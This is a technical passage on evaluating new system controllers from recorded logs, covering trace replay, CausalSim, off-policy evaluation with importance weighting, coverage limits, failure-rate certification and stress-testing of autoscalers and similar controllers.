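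### Replay, step by step

The simplest replay feeds the recorded observations to the new policy and notes its choices. This can reveal crashes, absurd actions and disagreements with the old controller, but every observation comes from a situation that the old controller created. To see where the new policy's own choices lead, an engineer needs a simulator as well:

1. The engineer decides which quantities to take from the log and which the simulator will calculate.
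2. The simulator starts in a recorded state, such as ten replicas.
3. It reads the next recorded demand and calculates utilisation from its own replica count.
4. The policy receives that reading and chooses an action, which the simulator applies after a realistic delay.
5. The simulator records response times and failures, then carries its new state into the next step.

The result of a replay is valid only if the new controller's choices would not have changed the quantities taken from the log. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the exogenous trace assumption.

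Suppose each replica of the checkout service can handle one request per second, and demand rises from six requests per second to nine. The old autoscaler was still running ten replicas, so the log shows 90% utilisation. In the replay, the new policy has already moved to twelve replicas, so the simulator divides nine by twelve and gives the policy a reading of 75%, because the recorded 90% would be wrong. The 75% is correct as long as shoppers would have sent the same nine requests with either number of replicas.

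A log that contains only utilisation and replica counts may still be enough to reconstruct demand. If each replica can handle one request a second, ten replicas at 90% utilisation are serving nine requests a second. The conversion fails under overload, when the engineer most needs to know the true demand. If twelve requests arrive each second, the ten replicas run at 100% utilisation and the reconstructed demand is ten requests a second, which is two too few.

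Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has logs that make one decision unusually easy to evaluate. When a machine stops responding, a controller must decide how long to wait before restarting or replacing it. Azure's old policy always waited up to ten minutes. If a machine recovered after four, a five-minute wait would have been long enough, and a three-minute wait would have interrupted the recovery needlessly. The log therefore shows what would have happened with any shorter wait, and Agarwal and colleagues used it to estimate that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19%. Because these outcomes are known, *Sayer* (2021) used 13,500 such events to check methods that estimate performance from less complete logs. The advantage disappears once a new policy takes over, because if it restarts a machine after three minutes, nobody finds out whether the machine would have recovered in the fourth.

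Few traces are that complete, but many planning problems have inputs that the controller plausibly doesn't affect. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) treats customers' requests for virtual machines this way, and replays historical requests from a large public cloud to test policies for placing the machines. This assumption is reasonable while the cloud has room. If a policy packs the machines so badly that it has to refuse customers, some customers will ask again or leave, and the recorded requests will no longer apply.

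### When the old controller shaped the demand

Retries are an example of demand that a controller creates. Suppose a sale doubles new requests from six to twelve a second, and the old autoscaler stays at ten replicas for a minute. Each request beyond capacity fails, and the shopper's browser sends it again in the next 15-second step. The log records total requests without marking which are retries. An engineer then replays this log with a faster policy that has fifteen replicas ready when the sale begins. All figures in the table are in requests per second.

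| Step | New requests | Total in the log | Failures under the old autoscaler | Failures in the replay | Failures the new policy would really have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The replay attributes 60 failed requests to the new policy in that minute. If that policy had actually been running, there would have been none, because with fifteen replicas nobody would have needed to retry.

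The bias can also make a dangerous candidate look safer than it is. Suppose the fast policy was running when the log was recorded, so the log shows twelve requests a second throughout, and the engineer replays it with a candidate that stays at ten replicas. A simulator without retries counts 120 failures in the first minute, but the live service would have had 300, with more to follow. This second mistake may well be the more common one, because operators tend to run established services with spare capacity, so their logs contain few retries.

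Slow answers can also reduce the number of requests, because many users wait for one page before they ask for the next. *LLMRunner* (2026), a test framework for services that run large language models, calls this a closed loop. If 100 shoppers each think for nine seconds and wait one second for an answer, together they send ten requests a second. If the answer takes eleven seconds, they send only five. A log recorded under a slow autoscaler therefore contains too few requests from these shoppers and too many from those who retry, and an engineer cannot tell which effect is larger without more information.

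The remedy is to record what caused each request. Several recent tools do this for AI agents, whose next request to a language model usually depends on the last answer. The problem is especially clear in agents' traces because a faster server receives the later requests sooner. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a tool that looks for earlier answers inside later requests to work out which requests had to wait for others, then sends each request only after those it depends on have finished. *AgentReplay* (2026) specifies that the work and its order should come from the log, while waiting times and cache hits should depend on the system under test.

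*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports that this kind of replay reproduced the total response times of eight applications with a mean error below 3%. The error was measured against the original runs, so the result shows that the tool accurately reproduces a known workload, which is easier than predicting how an untried configuration would perform. These tools also make the agent repeat its recorded steps, even when a slow server would have led it to give up or try something else.

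The equivalent for the checkout service is an identifier that stays the same when a browser repeats a request. With it, the engineer can replay only the first attempts and let the simulator generate the retries. The trace will still lack the requests that shoppers would have made if they hadn't given up and gone elsewhere.

Published cluster traces need similar care because some of the tasks they record depend on the scheduler in use at the time. Going by median rates, Borg handled 0.66 resubmitted tasks for every new one in 2011 and 2.26 in 2019. Some were resubmitted because Borg had evicted them to make room for others, and a different scheduler would have evicted different tasks. Tirmazi and colleagues found evictions in only 3.2% of jobs and reservations, so much of the resubmission probably has other causes. An engineer comparing schedulers should still begin with new tasks alone.

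Running times have the same weakness. At Alibaba, placing ordinary processor jobs beside GPU training can lower the training jobs' 90th-percentile GPU utilisation by 18%, and machines under the same network switch exchange data 27% faster in one benchmark than machines under different ones. A job's recorded duration therefore depends partly on where the old scheduler put it. Li and colleagues replayed two months of their trace using a method that packs jobs more tightly, which cut the number of partly filled machines by 20.2%. That result depends mostly on the sizes of the jobs, which their owners chose. A claim that the jobs would also finish sooner would depend on the recorded durations, so it would need better evidence than a replay.

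### CausalSim: estimating the hidden conditions

Sometimes, as in video streaming, every field in the log depends on the controller. A streaming controller like Pensieve chooses the picture quality of each short chunk of video, and the log records how fast the chunk arrived. That speed depends on both the network and the chosen quality, because a connection takes time to reach full speed and a small, low-quality chunk may finish downloading first. The log doesn't record the network's capacity, which would be safe to replay.

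A conventional simulator ignores this. It takes the recorded speed and calculates the seconds of video waiting in the viewer's buffer as

next buffer = max(0, current buffer − chunk size ÷ recorded speed) + chunk duration

Alomar and colleagues tested this formula on data from Puffer, a streaming service that researchers use for experiments. When they replayed one algorithm's sessions using a second algorithm, the resulting buffer levels resembled the first algorithm's instead of the second's. A neural network trained on the logs in the usual way had the same fault.

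Their alternative, CausalSim, splits the problem into two equations:

recorded speed = F(action, hidden conditions)

next state = G(current state, recorded speed, action)

The hidden conditions include the capacity of the link and the other traffic on it. CausalSim estimates them for every step of the log, then keeps them fixed and changes the action. This is difficult because the log contains neither the conditions nor the function F.

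Randomised trials make the estimate possible. Puffer assigns every viewing session to one of several algorithms at random, so over many sessions each algorithm runs on the same mixture of good and bad connections. CausalSim relies on the fact that the hidden conditions must therefore have the same distribution for every algorithm, even though the recorded speeds differ.

A small example shows how it fills the gaps. Imagine two algorithms, one that always picks low quality and one that always picks high, and suppose that speed is simply a number for the action multiplied by a number for the conditions. The log gives one speed, in megabits per second, for each step:

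| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 2.4 | 3.6 | ? | ? |
| High quality | ? | ? | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The low-quality steps average 3.0 and the high-quality steps average 4.0. Since the conditions were the same on average, the action must account for the difference, so high quality multiplies the speed by 4/3. Step 1 would therefore have reached 3.2 with high quality, and step 3 would have reached 2.4 with low quality. With only four steps, the averages could easily differ by chance, so a real calculation needs thousands of steps.

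Mathematicians call this matrix completion, or tensor completion when each step has several measurements and the table gains a third dimension. Standard methods cannot do it here. Even in the simplest case they need about four known entries per column, and a log has one. They also expect the gaps to be random, whereas a controller chooses its actions in response to earlier readings. Alomar and colleagues prove that data from a randomised trial are enough if four conditions hold:

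1. The table has low *rank*, meaning that a small number r of hidden factors explains all its entries. In the example, r is 1.
2. For each action, the measurements determine the hidden factors uniquely.
3. Each step has at least r measurements.
4. The trial includes at least r policies for every available action, and they behave differently enough from each other.

An autoscaler that can add, keep or remove a replica has three actions. For this autoscaler, the theorem requires three policies in the trial if there is one hidden factor, or six policies and two measurements at each step if there are two. These conditions are sufficient, though not all of them are necessary, and they give an idea of how much variety the data must contain.

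The method in the proof works poorly when the rank is only approximately low, so the practical version uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden conditions from the action and the recorded speed. The second predicts, from that estimate alone, which algorithm chose the action. The third predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the estimated conditions. Training rewards accurate predictions of the next state. It also rewards the first network when the second can't identify the algorithm, because an estimate that reveals the algorithm is still influenced by its choices. This version has no mathematical guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from tests.

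Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on Puffer data from July 2020 to June 2021, which covered more than 230,000 streams and five algorithms. They left out one algorithm, trained CausalSim on the other four and predicted how the missing one had performed. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and real distributions of buffer levels. On average, CausalSim's error was 53% lower than the conventional simulator's and 61% lower than the ordinary neural network's. Its predictions of stalling, the share of time viewers spend waiting for video, were off by 2–28%, compared with 49–68% for the conventional simulator and 29–187% for the network.

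CausalSim's gains came mostly from hard cases. In about 30% of comparisons, where the old and new algorithms made similar choices, the ordinary network was slightly better. CausalSim also ranked two closely matched algorithms in the wrong order.

A live trial was a harder test of CausalSim. An algorithm called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than a rival, BBA, and the team suspected poor settings. Over two days, they simulated more than 150 variants of the two algorithms. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than a retuned BOLA1, while the conventional simulator predicted that the same variant would stall 34% more than BBA. When the team ran the variant on Puffer with real viewers, BBA stalled 43% more than the variant. The viewers and their networks had changed by the time of the trial, so the direction of the result is more informative than how close the figures are. In this one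 trial of one algorithm, relying on conventional replay would have led the team to discard an improvement.

CausalSim also worked for a task where ordinary replay is impossible. In a synthetic test with eight servers of unknown speeds, it predicted how long each job would have taken on a different server with a median error of 24%, against 124% for the ordinary network. Processing time in the simulation was exactly job size divided by server speed, the same multiplicative pattern as in the small example, so a real cluster could be harder.

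The most important assumption for safety is that the controller does not affect the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues say that this assumption rules out network routing, for example, because a new route has different conditions. The assumption would also fail for the checkout service if waiting retries were among the hidden conditions, since a slow autoscaler creates them. Recording the number of waiting retries would make them part of the observed state, which the model can handle. A second autoscaler that reacts to the first would also violate the assumption, and there would be no similarly simple fix.

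The randomised trial is also an obstacle, because several policies must already have run on the live service, and somebody needed other evidence that they were safe enough to try. The tests on Puffer measured averages and whole distributions, which a rare condition seen in a handful of sessions barely affects. CausalSim could therefore be badly wrong about such a condition without losing much accuracy in those tests.

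### Asking a learned model what would have happened

An operator with one cooling plant, a year of logs from its existing controls and no randomised trial can train a model of the plant on those logs and use it to estimate what other settings would have done. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) does this for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, with 49,869 ten-minute records from 2023.

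The model uses the computing load and the temperatures and flows of the cooling water to predict how much power the cooling and other support equipment draws, typically 0.6 to 0.8 megawatts. Its average error on test data is 0.026 megawatts. For every ten-minute interval, a program tries small changes, raising the supply temperature by up to 1.5°C or reducing the flows by up to 10%, and picks the change with the largest predicted saving.

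The estimated saving for the year depends heavily on which changes count. With only basic physical limits, it is 126.8 megawatt-hours (MWh). Jadhav and Liu then cap the saving in each interval at the "excess", the amount by which the plant's actual power exceeded the model's prediction, and the total drops to 82.1 MWh. Finally, they keep only changes that are large enough to matter, do not follow each other too quickly and stay within the usual range of the data, which leaves 13.4 MWh. They call 82.1 a practical upper bound and 13.4 a defensible lower bound. The two differ by a factor of six, although they come from the same year of data and the same model. Both are small compared with the roughly 5,800 MWh that the equipment would use in those hours at 0.7 megawatts.

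Even that range is probably too narrow, because the upper figure may consist largely of model error. The excess is the total energy used above the model's predictions, with no offset for intervals in which the plant used less than predicted. A model whose errors are evenly spread around zero will therefore produce an excess equal to half the average size of its errors multiplied by the time. Across the training and test data, the average size was about 0.0206 megawatts. Half of that over 8,311 hours is 85.7 MWh, and Jadhav and Liu report an excess of 85.2 MWh. Some of it may be real waste, but model error alone would produce about the same total.

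The savings have the same flaw, since the program calculates them by subtracting the model's prediction from the plant's *measured* power. It would credit a change that did nothing with a saving whenever the model's prediction was too low. Jadhav and Liu argue that random errors largely cancel over a year, which is true of a plain sum but not of one that sets every negative value to zero. They also estimate the uncertainty from a constant error of 0.026 megawatts at about 13 MWh a year, but over these hours it would come to about 215 MWh.

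The replay breaks the rule about what to take from the log, because for each hypothetical change the program keeps the recorded temperature of the water returning from the computers. The computers give off the same heat whatever the flow, so a smaller flow must come back warmer. If water enters at 20°C and returns at 30°C, cutting the flow by 5% raises the return temperature to about 30.5°C. The program leaves it at 30°C, so it calculates that the plant has 5% less heat to remove. The model is built so that less heat can never mean more power, which biases the estimate towards a saving. The program also treats each ten-minute interval separately, so any warmth left over from a change in one interval isn't carried into the next.

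Jadhav and Liu acknowledge that they have not tested the changes on the live plant, and they describe the 13.4 MWh as order-of-magnitude guidance. They also report that no accepted change broke a safety limit. Those limits include a maximum temperature for the water going in and a minimum for its flow, but no maximum temperature for the water coming out. Insufficient cooling would appear first in that outlet temperature, which the program had held at its recorded value.

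## Estimating failure rates from logged decisions

If a decision trace includes action probabilities, an engineer can use it to estimate how often a different policy would have failed, without a simulator. This method, called off-policy evaluation, uses outcomes recorded under the logging policy, the controller in charge at the time. It works best when decisions don't affect one another and the outcomes being estimated are common. An autoscaler's decisions build on each other and its worst failures are rare, so its logs support much weaker claims.

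### Weighting each outcome

Suppose the shop's log contains 1,000 decisions made in similar conditions, with ten replicas at about 80% utilisation. In each case, the old autoscaler added a replica with probability 0.1 and otherwise kept the number unchanged. The new policy would add a replica with probability 0.8. A breach means that too many requests were slow in the five minutes after a decision.

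| Action | Decisions | Breaches | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a replica | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Keep ten | 900 | 27 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.222 |

The weight is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's, and the estimate adds up the weights of the breaches:

estimated breach rate = (2 × 8 + 27 × 0.222) ÷ 1,000 = 22 ÷ 1,000 = 2.2%

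The failure rate in the log itself is 2.9%. The weighting works because the logging probability cancels out. Additions make up a tenth of the log and each has a weight of 8, so they contribute 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 of the total, which is their share under the new policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the general form of this method, called importance weighting. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many logs, as long as the logging policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take.

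An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends checking the effective sample size, roughly the number of the new policy's own decisions that the log is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ 6,444 ≈ 155

After weighting, the 1,000 logged decisions give about as much information as 155 decisions made by the new policy itself. Two breaches among the additions account for 16 of the 22 weighted breaches. One fewer breach among the additions would have lowered the estimate from 2.2% to 1.4%, and one more would have raised it to 3.0%. The log therefore does not show that the new policy is safer than the old one.

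### Actions that the log never contains

Coverage is the degree to which a trace contains the situations and actions that a new policy would produce. The log of a deterministic controller, such as the Kubernetes formula, doesn't cover alternatives to the actions the controller took. If the old autoscaler had kept ten replicas all 1,000 times, the weight for adding replicas would be 0.8 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

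A program may not report an error, however, because the log contains no cases of adding a replica for it to weight. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 records are breaches. The program gives every record a weight of 0.2 and reports a breach rate of 0.6%, which assumes that no breaches occur in the 80% of cases where the new policy would add a replica. The effective sample size is still the full 1,000 because the weights are equal, but the average weight reveals the problem, since it should be close to 1 and is only 0.2. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias in estimates for ranking systems when the estimator relies on randomness that the logging policy lacks.

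Without further assumptions, the log only places the new policy's breach rate between 0.6% and 80.6%, since the missing additions might never cause a breach or always cause one. More records from the same controller would not narrow this range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows such ranges by assuming that outcomes change smoothly between similar situations. For example, the log might show a 2% breach rate for additions at 67% utilisation and contain no additions at 62%. If the rate can change by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point of utilisation, the rate at 62% lies between 1% and 3%. The engineer has to justify the 0.2 limit from other knowledge, which would be difficult near full capacity, where response times rise steeply.

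### Randomness that is already there

Many systems already make random choices. Load balancers often pick a server at random, and the Redis cache samples items at random when freeing memory. In *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* (2017), Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues propose collecting these decisions from existing logs and working out their probabilities from the program's code or by statistical regression. Engineers can then evaluate many policies from a single log, whereas a live trial must divide its traffic among them.

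The approach worked for Azure's decisions about how long to wait for unresponsive machines, where the log shows what would have happened with every shorter wait. Lecuyer and colleagues hid all but one randomly chosen outcome for each event and tried to recover the known answer from the remaining outcomes. With 3,500 events, the median error was 8%.

It failed for a load balancer. They set up the Nginx web server to send requests at random to two servers, the second slower than the first by a constant amount. Both slowed down as their open connections increased. Lecuyer and colleagues then estimated the average response time of several policies from the log and ran each policy for real:

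| Policy | Estimate from the log | Measured when run |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.44 s | 0.44 s |
| Choose the least loaded server | 0.36 s | 0.38 s |
| Always choose server 1 | 0.31 s | 0.70 s |
| Learned policy | 0.32 s | 0.35 s |

Server 1 was always faster in the log because it handled only half the requests. Sending it every request overloads it, but an estimate that weights decisions individually doesn't account for that effect. The estimate therefore ranked this policy best when it was actually the worst, even though the log covered both actions well.

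### Why long sequences defeat the method

The autoscaler has the same problem, because removing a replica changes all later readings. The standard correction gives each sequence of decisions a weight by multiplying the weights of its steps. Ten replica additions in a row, each with a weight of 8, get a combined weight of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

Those ten steps last two and a half minutes. If conditions stayed the same, the new policy would make ten additions in a row in about 11% of ten-step sequences, and the old policy in one of every ten billion. At 576 sequences a day, the old policy would do this about once every 47,500 years. Most sequences are less extreme, but the effective sample size still shrinks by a factor of about 6.4 per step. After ten steps, it takes 124 million logged sequences to provide as much information as one run of the new policy.

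Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. It is mild only when the new policy is very close to the old one. Even if no step has a weight above 1.001, the product can reach 316 over a day's 5,760 decisions. Jiang and Li (2015) describe two refinements in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, though neither removes the exponential growth. The first weights each outcome only by the decisions up to that point. The second divides by the average weight, which adds some bias but makes the estimate steadier.

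A sequence of two decisions can be enough to ruin an estimate if the logged decisions were very unevenly distributed. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tried to evaluate treatment policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, with two decisions per patient and six options at each decision. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total.

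A more promising approach is to weight each record by how often the new policy would be in the recorded state and take the recorded action, divided by how often that combination occurs in the log. This ignores the order of earlier decisions, so it assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next. For example, twelve replicas at 75% utilisation must behave the same way however the service got there. The frequencies also have to be estimated.

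Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that a hidden variable can make the number of logged runs needed to evaluate a new policy grow exponentially with the length of each run. In the paper's example, the first action may set a hidden switch that determines the final outcome, and any later "reset" action overwrites it. The new policy never resets. The old policy gives every action a probability of at least one sixth, but its choices depend on its earlier actions. Only runs without a reset provide information about the new policy, and these become rarer as runs get longer. Identifying the new policy's value correctly 90% of the time takes 43 logged runs of four steps, or 143,982 runs of 24 steps.

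If the log recorded the switch after the first action, four runs would be enough, regardless of length. Running the new policy itself would take seven. Jajoo built the example as a worst case, and ordinary systems should be easier. But waiting retries could have the same effect in the checkout service as the switch has in the example, so adding them to the log might help more than years of extra records without them.

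### Model-based and doubly robust estimates

A model-based estimate does not use weights. For single decisions, the engineer fits a model to the log to predict the breach rate for each state and action, then averages these predictions using the new policy's probabilities. For sequences, the model also predicts the next state, so the engineer can simulate the new policy. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a detailed model of a cooling plant to test policies this way before deployment, and the CausalSim simulator of Alomar and colleagues is also model-based. *Deoxys* (2024) applies a model to individual repair decisions in a cloud, estimating how much downtime the other available action would have caused. The old policy's choice matched the model's in 67% of cases, and the claimed saving in the rest depends on the model being right.

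Model-based estimates vary little from one log to the next, which can make them look more reliable than they are. They depend on the model being accurate in the situations the new policy would reach, including those the log hardly covers. Jiang and Li warn that the bias from an inaccurate model is generally hard to measure from the data.

Rhee's study shows how convincing such a bias can be. Because the effective sample of patients was so small, Rhee switched to a model-based method, and a learned treatment policy appeared to outperform the doctors with a p-value of 0.0002. But the outcome score partly reflected how ill patients were on arrival, and sicker patients also received more intensive treatment. After Rhee subtracted the part of the score predicted by patients' initial condition, the advantage fell by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Heavy demand could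 similarly bias an autoscaler's evaluation, because it leads to both added capacity and slow requests. Rhee also found that the learning algorithms' predictions of their own success were 5 to 131 times higher than a separately fitted estimate, so an operator should not accept a trained policy's own score as evidence.

The doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) introduced it for single decisions of this kind:

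estimate = model's prediction for the new policy + average of [weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)]

Suppose a model predicts a 2.5% breach rate after adding replicas and 3% after keeping ten. The new policy adds replicas in 80% of its decisions and keeps ten in the rest, so the model's estimate for it is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.6%. In the log, the breach rate after additions was 2%, half a point lower than predicted. The correction is therefore 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 points, which lowers the estimate to 2.2%.

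If the log contains the true action probabilities and covers the new policy's actions, this estimate is unbiased even when the model is wrong. If the engineer has to estimate the probabilities too, the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows, as long as either the estimated probabilities or the model is correct. Where the log doesn't cover the new policy's actions, it has no data for correcting the model. Jiang and Li extend the method to sequences by applying the correction at every step. The weights are still multiplied together across steps, but they scale the model's errors instead of the full outcomes, so a good model makes the estimate vary much less.

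This helps less with rare failures. A perfect model can predict that 2% of additions lead to a breach, but not which ones, and that randomness stays in the estimate. In the example of 1,000 decisions, even a perfect model would remove less than 2% of the variance.

Jiang and Li also require the records used for evaluation to be separate from those used to train the policy or fit the model. Comparing many candidates on one log is also risky, because the winner may have been lucky. *Beyond IPS* (2026) compared advertising policies on production data without logged probabilities. The estimated gap between the best two averaged 0.15%, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples. The paper recommends a live trial for candidates that close.

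### Paying for coverage with small risks

An operator can create coverage by letting the controller make a small share of its decisions at random. Suppose the shop randomises 1% of the decisions made while utilisation is below 70%. If there are 4,500 such decisions a day, 45 are random, and 15 of those remove a replica. The existing limit of two removals a minute still applies.

If one in 1,000 of these removals causes a breach, the experiment will cause about one extra breach every 67 days. Evidence accumulates slowly because, in evaluating a policy that always removes a replica in these conditions, each logged removal would have a weight of 300. Lecuyer and colleagues calculate that doubling the smallest action probability halves the amount of data required. Because of the safety limits, the log will still contain no data on removals at 85% utilisation, where they are most dangerous.

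Randomising each decision separately rarely produces the long sequences of choices that another policy would make. A load balancer that picks between two servers at random chooses the same one twenty times in a row about once in half a million attempts. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest randomising each server's share of the traffic over a longer period instead. For the autoscaler, an operator could draw each hour's utilisation target from 55%, 60% and 65% with equal probability. If little carries over from one hour to the next, each hour counts as one decision, and the hours at 65% get a weight of only 3 when used to evaluate a policy that always chooses 65%.

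Other researchers try to place the randomness where it is most useful. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) chooses action probabilities to minimize the error of later estimates, even when the firm does not yet know which policies it will evaluate. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) start from a fixed log and add a limited number of trial runs. They look for "audit blind spots", the states and actions that are common under the new policy and rare in the log, and design a separate policy to visit them. That policy has to reach each state through the system's normal behaviour, so it cannot jump straight into an overload. It also acts on the real system or a test copy. Some blind spots may exist because the old controller avoided danger, so visiting them on the real system could be unsafe.

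*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses a short pilot to find the steps that most affect the average of the worst runs, then directs extra tests to those steps. The pilot can miss a rare but serious outcome, and the method then gives too few tests to the step where that outcome can occur.

### Certifying a limit on rare breaches

Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, ask how much logged data is necessary to certify that a policy rarely exceeds a limit. They tested 32 candidate policies for choosing which of five language models should answer a request. The certificate had to state, with 95% confidence, that no more than a given share of requests would exceed a cost budget. The table shows roughly how many logged requests they needed to obtain one in 90% of attempts:

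| Permitted share over budget | All choices random | Half random | One fifth random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 3,600 | 8,600 |
| 1% | 8,600 | 16,700 | 50,300 |

In their theory, the amount of data required is proportional to W × u × log(K/δ) ÷ γ², where W is the largest weight, u is the permitted share of breaches, K is the number of candidates, δ is the accepted risk of a false certificate, and γ is the margin by which a safe policy stays below the limit. If γ is a fixed fraction of u, such as half, the requirement grows in proportion to W ÷ u. The number of candidates matters much less because it enters through a logarithm, but leaving it out is still a mistake. In one of their simulations, a method that ignored the selection among candidates issued false certificates about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

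If the same scaling held for the shop's limit of 0.1% with 1% of choices made at random, a certificate would take five to six million logged decisions, or between two and three years at one decision every 15 seconds. This estimate is optimistic because the theory covers only decisions that do not affect each other.

The way an operator summarises old logs can greatly increase the number of requests needed for certification. Many systems delete individual records and keep only totals. If the totals count only the weighted requests that stayed within budget, you can no longer tell from them which action led to each failure. When all choices were random and the limit was 5%, certification from such totals took 26,700 requests instead of 1,900. Bourigault and Bourigault show that also keeping the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each candidate restores the better certificate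 without new data.

Engineers can also weight test conditions instead of actions. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a learned robot controller that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so ordinary testing takes around 2,800 runs to produce one failure. The testers draw difficult scenarios more often and reduce their weight in the final estimate. They also draw some scenarios from the full range, because otherwise they could never observe a failure in a scenario they considered easy.

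### When nothing has failed

Many logs contain no serious failures at all. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this 95% upper bound to surgeons who had performed more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. A record of 1,000 decisions without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.3%. To support a rate below one in 1,000 for random removals, the shop would need 3,000 removals without a breach, which would take 200 days at 15 a day.

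For failures over time, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate of three divided by the length of the record. An operator therefore needs about three failure-free years to support a claim of less than one failure a year. One failure-free year is compatible with a rate of up to three failures a year. If one failure occurs during the record, the operator needs about 4.7 years in total.

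The bound applies only to the policy that produced the record. Suppose all 1,000 decisions in the first example had avoided a breach. Only 100 of them were additions, so additions could still cause a breach up to 3% of the time. The new policy chooses additions 80% of the time, so its breach rate could be as high as 2.4%, eight times the bound for the old policy.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a data centre. A year contains about 2.1 million 15-second steps, and if none of them fails, treating them as separate trials gives an upper bound of about 1.4 failures per million steps. But if a bad day is bad from beginning to end, the year contains only 365 trials, and the bound rises 5,760-fold to 0.8% of all steps. If the danger comes from a shop's big sales and it has held four, all without failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the share of sales that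 go wrong.

Adding more services does not necessarily solve this. A thousand services running the same policy accumulate three service-years in little more than a day. But they all share that day's weather, network and software versions, and an unusual reading the following week could make them all fail together. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines the same issue for a nuclear plant's protection system. It finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Its method has assessors state how much they doubt the assumption, then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with that doubt. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated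 Tests* (2022) derives similar bounds and also applies them to self-driving vehicles.

A bound calculated from three years without failures applies to the demand, hardware and policy of those years. If the operator retrains its autoscaler every quarter, each version runs for at most three months, and a quarter without failures is compatible with a rate of up to twelve failures a year. To count earlier quarters too, the operator has to argue, from evidence other than the failure-free record, that the new version is no more likely to fail than its predecessors.

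## Stress tests and fair comparisons before deployment

Most days in a recorded trace are ordinary, so an operator who wants to stress-test a new autoscaler usually has to construct a bad day by making the recorded conditions harder. To find out whether the autoscaler is an improvement, the operator also runs a *comparator* under the same conditions. This is the controller that the learned one is measured against. A poorly chosen comparator can distort the result as much as an unrealistic stress test.

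### Making a trace harder

Engineers can alter the demand or the controller's readings of it. To imitate late telemetry, the simulator gives the policy the utilisation from ten seconds ago. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) warns that monitoring in real systems can be late, new capacity needs time to warm up, and information about the cluster can be incomplete. A test that gives the policy instant readings is therefore unrealistic.

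Bursts only require new timestamps. Squeezing ten minutes of recorded requests into two raises the arrival rate fivefold without changing the day's total. To give job sizes a heavier tail, meaning more very large jobs, the engineer replaces their distribution. Suppose a request needs one second of processor time on average. Under an exponential distribution, a common choice in simulators, the chance that a request needs more than ten seconds is

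e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 22,000

Under a Pareto distribution with the same average and an exponent of 1.5, the smallest request takes a third of a second, and the chance is

(⅓ ÷ 10)^1.5 ≈ 1 in 164

Khilji and colleagues chose this exponent to match Google's cluster workload. The distribution has infinite variance, so a few enormous jobs can dominate a test's average.

Engineers can corrupt a reading with random error or with the most damaging error of a given size. For a neural network, the fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising or lowering each input would push the output further from the original choice, then moves each input by the same small amount in its harmful direction.

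Failing a stress test that no controller could pass reveals little about a controller. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that varied a network link's bandwidth to make a congestion controller waste as much capacity as possible. When it could choose any bandwidth from 1 to 96 megabits per second, the adversary jumped between the extremes. They then capped the average change per step at 48 megabits per second and, as a baseline, generated random traces under the same cap. The traces remain rough because the cap is still about half the full range.

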